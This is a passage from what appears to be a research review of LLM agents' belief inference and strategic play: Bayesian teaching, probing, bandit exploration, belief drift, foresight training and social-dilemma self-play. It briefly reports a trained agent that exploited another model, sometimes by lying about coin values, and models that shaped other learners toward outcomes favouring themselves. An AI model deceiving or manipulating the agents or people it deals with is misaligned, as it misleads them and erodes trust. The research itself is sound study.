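| It doesn't look ahead unless prompted | Asking what each move will lead to | Predicting only the other player's next move |
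| Training on single-user tasks gave it no practice with agents that react | Training it in play with such agents | More training on tasks where nobody reacts |

An agent can have several of these problems at once, and some interventions can't separate them. Writing the correct belief into the prompt should help an agent that never inferred it, but may also help one that inferred it and didn't use it. Steering a decoded belief changed models' moves only weakly. Writing the belief into the prompt changed their moves more but didn't reliably raise payoffs, so neither result shows which problem the models had.

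### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training can teach a model to make an inference it otherwise misses. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then sees which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's preferences stay fixed, so the model can infer them from the choices. There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a simple program can apply Bayes' rule exactly.

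After five rounds, the Bayesian program picked the right flight 81% of the time. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time, the same as after one round and barely better than guessing. Llama 3 70B improved from 45% to 58%. Asking models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds. The extra rounds should have helped a model that was updating slowly, so the weaker models were probably not making the inference at all.

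Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on example conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it recommended whatever the Bayesian program would have, including the program's early mistakes. The table shows Gemma's accuracy after five rounds, on flights and on two tasks it was not trained on.

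| Gemma 2 9B | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on the user's actual choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian program's choices | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same order in all three tasks. The Bayesian program makes mistakes but is a better teacher than one that is always right, because it gives the same answer whenever the evidence is the same. Suppose a user's first choice makes it 70% likely that they care most about price and 30% likely that they care most about speed. The Bayesian program always recommends the cheap flight next, while the perfect teacher recommends the fast one to 30% of such users. A model trained by the perfect teacher therefore sees different answers after identical evidence, which makes the rule harder to learn.

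The trained models also improved from round to round with 500 human participants. The original models did fairly well with people, probably because most people prefer cheaper flights. But these models didn't improve as they saw more choices.

### Separating better beliefs from better use of them

Bayesian teaching could have improved the models' beliefs, their use of those beliefs, or both. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) investigates this by training probes to decode beliefs about the user's preferences from Qiu and colleagues' Gemma models. The probes decoded almost nothing from the original model, which supports the idea that it never inferred those preferences. They decoded beliefs from both trained versions, and these were more accurate in the version that received Bayesian teaching.

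The researchers then gave the decoded beliefs to ordinary software that calculates the best flight. The table shows how often each set of recommendations matched the Bayesian program's.

| What Gemma learned from | Its own recommendations | Calculated from its decoded beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The Bayesian program's choices | 84% | 86% |
| The user's actual choices | 69% | 78% |

The calculation barely helped the model that had learned from the Bayesian program, so most of its remaining errors seem to come from its beliefs. The other model gained nine percentage points, which suggests it wasn't using everything it had inferred. It still scored eight points lower than the first model, so its beliefs were also worse.

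Tsvilodub and colleagues got a similar result when they shifted the models' activations towards those typical of a particular preference, such as a strong preference for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model that had learned from the Bayesian program got this right 77% of the time, and the other model 52%, close to chance. Giving the second model the first model's beliefs raised its score only to 61%, so better beliefs alone didn't close the gap.

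The probes were trained on the Bayesian program's beliefs, so they may have done some of the inference themselves. If so, the results overstate how much the second model knew but didn't use.

These are single-agent results. The user reveals the right answer whatever the model recommends, so a bad recommendation doesn't reduce the evidence the model receives or provoke retaliation. The results show that training can improve beliefs about something fixed, but not that the improvement would last against a partner who changes strategy in response to the model.

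### Giving a model its opponent's belief

*Beyond Successful Play* uses opponents that do react. In its game of hide-and-seek, both players simultaneously choose one of two places. The seeker wins if they choose the same place, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents are programs, so the researchers know exactly what each one predicts about the agent's next move.

Researchers asked GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's belief, predict its move and choose a response, then replaced the reported belief with the opponent's actual one. Across 54 decisions from recorded games, GPT-5.4's agreement with the best move rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. Giving it the opponent's actual beliefs from other decisions did not have the same benefit.

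Even with the opponent's belief written into the prompt, GPT-5.4 still had to work out how the opponent would act on it. For example, a hider that expects the seeker to go left will go right, so the seeker should go right too. GPT-5.4 could evidently manage that step. In a separate test, however, its reports of the opponent's belief were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Its main problem in this game therefore seems to be failing to infer the opponent's belief, although putting the belief in the prompt may also have made it easier to use.

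Better play doesn't show that training has repaired the inference, because in a game with only two moves, a bad estimate can still lead to the right choice. Training Qwen2.5-7B on examples of the best move raised its average score over 50 rounds as seeker against one adaptive opponent from −13.5 to +2.3. After a related training run that also improved its play, its predictions of the opponent's moves were still less accurate than always predicting 50%.

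Training the same model directly on the opponent's probabilities much improved its predictions, but only when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. Without that description, its error was more than four times as large. Leaving the description out of half the training examples reduced this error by about a third.

### Working out the right choice and not taking it

The clearest evidence that a model can make an inference and fail to act on it comes from a task with no other players. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. They told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the Upper Confidence Bound rule, calculate each button's score and press the highest-scoring button.

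The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even when it did, it chose what the researchers call the greedy button 58% of the time and the right one 21% of the time (the paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%). They call this the knowing–doing gap.

The greedy button is the one with the highest score among those the model has already tried. It can differ from the right button only when the model hasn't tried the right button. So the model repeatedly worked out that it should try a new button, then pressed one it had already tried. This is a narrower failure than being unable to act on knowledge. When the software made the agent try every button once at the start, the same model performed nearly as well as the rule itself.

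Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button, and received a training signal based on the reward. Both lost less reward after training. Before training, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40% of ten buttons in 50 rounds. Training raised this by 12 percentage points, and adding a bonus for pressing each untried button raised it to about 70%.

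Training therefore fixed the problem only partly, and ordinary rewards weren't enough to produce thorough exploration. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing–doing gap. But they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, while their main training results show better exploration and lower losses in smaller models. A direct test would have the trained model repeat the written calculation and check whether it now presses the button it identifies.

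Exploring in the button task can't provoke retaliation, so these results may not carry over to games where exploring can end cooperation. The only task with an opponent was tic-tac-toe, which involves no cooperation. There, training raised the 2-billion-parameter model's average result against a random player from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win. The model also learned to draw against a strong search program.

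### Copying the moves in the prompt

Schmied and colleagues also tested whether models repeat an action simply because it appears often. They gave each model a record of random button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. With many repetitions, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time.

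Pattern continuation therefore explains the smallest model's behaviour well but the largest model's poorly. Reinforcement learning reduced pattern continuation in the 2-billion-parameter model. The share of choices that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35% when the record contained at most ten repetitions, but it stayed high when the record contained more.

The evidence from social dilemmas is harder to interpret. Removing defections from the history restored much of the cooperation in most models tested. Pattern continuation predicts this, but the agents may also have cooperated because a cooperative history is a good reason to expect a cooperative partner. In the bandit problem, the record lists each press with its reward, so how often a button was pressed is no reason to prefer it. Researchers could run a similar test in a Prisoner's Dilemma by adding rounds from a game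 between two other players, which would change how often defection appears in the prompt without telling the agent anything about its partner.

### Answering until the belief settles

Some apparent failures to act on a belief may occur because the belief changes between the statement and the move. If so, stabilizing the belief should help. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of instability by having Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers visible.

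No new evidence arrives between answers, so a coherent model's probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. In the example Kim and colleagues show, Llama's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that Llama had given separately largely removed the drift. Fine-tuning the models to match their early probabilities to their later ones reduced the drift further.

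A belief that has settled isn't necessarily more accurate. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once. When it answered repeatedly with no separate answers to start from, the belief it settled on was right only 50% of the time. Starting from the five separate answers brought accuracy back to 78%, and fine-tuning left it about the same. One version of the fine-tuned method improved calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) on the commonsense questions, while another made it worse on a set of science questions.

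Some of the stability could come from pattern continuation, since a model that copies the mix of answers in its prompt will keep giving roughly that mix. Kim and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, that the model uses its earlier answers as a cue to how uncertain it is. Either way, the task contains no actions, new evidence or other agents. An agent in a game needs beliefs that stay the same between observations and change when the other player does something informative, but repeated answering tests only whether they stay the same.

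### Training a model to anticipate reactions

Prompts that draw attention to later consequences have helped, but usually for more than one possible reason. Universalization prompting made shared resources last longer, but it also gave agents the sustainable limit. Fine-tuning on forward-looking reasoning raised cooperation, but it may have simply taught the model to cooperate. In the games that Kang studied, simulating whole plans produced the cooperative pattern, while predicting only the next move did not. This is the result we would expect if a lack of look-ahead causes the failures, but software, rather than the language model, simulated the plans.

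*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build this ability into the model through self-play. Standard reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. The paper's method adds a term that estimates how a change in one player's behaviour would alter what the other learns, and how that would affect the first player.

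They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on two word games. In one, a speaker helps a listener identify an object in as few turns as possible. In the other, an attacker tries to trick a defender into saying a secret word. They then tested the models on seven other multiplayer games. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Model | Imitation only | Standard reinforcement learning | With the added term |
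|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.0 | 62.1 | 64.3 |

Adding the term raises scores by an average of two to three points over standard training. Some scores still fell, including Llama's on an auction game, which dropped from 28.9 before any training to 13.3. The term also adds lookahead only during training. The finished model may have learned to choose good moves without predicting others' reactions as it plays, and it isn't possible to tell from the scores whether it makes those predictions.

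### Practice with agents that react

If models fail because they lack practice, playing against other learners should help. Some results fit this. *MARSHAL* (2025) found that self-play in two-player games improved models' performance in general multi-agent systems. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to include other agents' reasoning in their own and reported an average improvement of 22.1% across several games. But these gains could come from better beliefs, better responses or more foresight.

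Practice alone made models worse at social dilemmas. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of open models by standard reinforcement learning in self-play. The models ended up playing greedily in all three games, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with disguised labels. Defecting earns more reward until the partner starts retaliating, so training reinforces it. The partner learns to defect too, and both end up worse off.

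The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each move. A move's advantage is how much better it turned out than average. The method replaces it with:

own advantage + β × other player's advantage × own earlier advantages

The last factor is a sum that gives recent moves more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. The term reinforces moves that help the other player when the agent has been doing well, and moves that hurt the other player when the agent has been doing badly. This produces a form of reciprocity much like tit-for-tat.

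In one of the games, two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. The player who values the coins more varies from round to round, so both do best over time by being honest and giving that player the coins. The table shows the average points per round for Qwen2.5-7B after three kinds of training.

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent |
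|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both players' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Training agents on their combined reward made them cooperate very well but left them easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated somewhat less but lost very little to greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent purely for its own reward against the finished Advantage Alignment model, the new agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, at a low reasoning setting, learned to exploit that model, sometimes by lying about who valued the coins more.

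Without the added term, every run ended in greedy play, even when the agents also practised against older versions of themselves. The method is not yet reliable, since two of the eight main runs still became greedy and all three attempts with Olmo 3 7B broke down. Training requires access to the other player's rewards, but the finished model doesn't need them.

Practice can also teach an agent to take advantage of how others learn. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the trained models steered other learners towards outcomes that favoured the trained models in some games, and towards outcomes that benefited both sides in others.

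The choice of practice partners may matter as much as the training method. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner it faced. The agents learned to cooperate under two different training methods, neither of which included a term for the partner's reactions.

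Two changes to this design led to mutual defection: training the agents only against other learners, and telling them whom they were facing. Weis and colleagues argue that varied, unidentified partners force an agent to adapt during the game, and that a partner can exploit an adapting agent by drawing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When both agents try this, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and training then reinforces that cooperation. An agent that already knows its partner's type has less need to adapt, so this process doesn't start.

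Practice helped only when the agents had to work out whom they were playing, which links the lack of practice to the missing inference. The agents were small sequence models trained only on this game. An LLM starts with behavior learned in earlier training, so the same mixture of partners might affect it differently.
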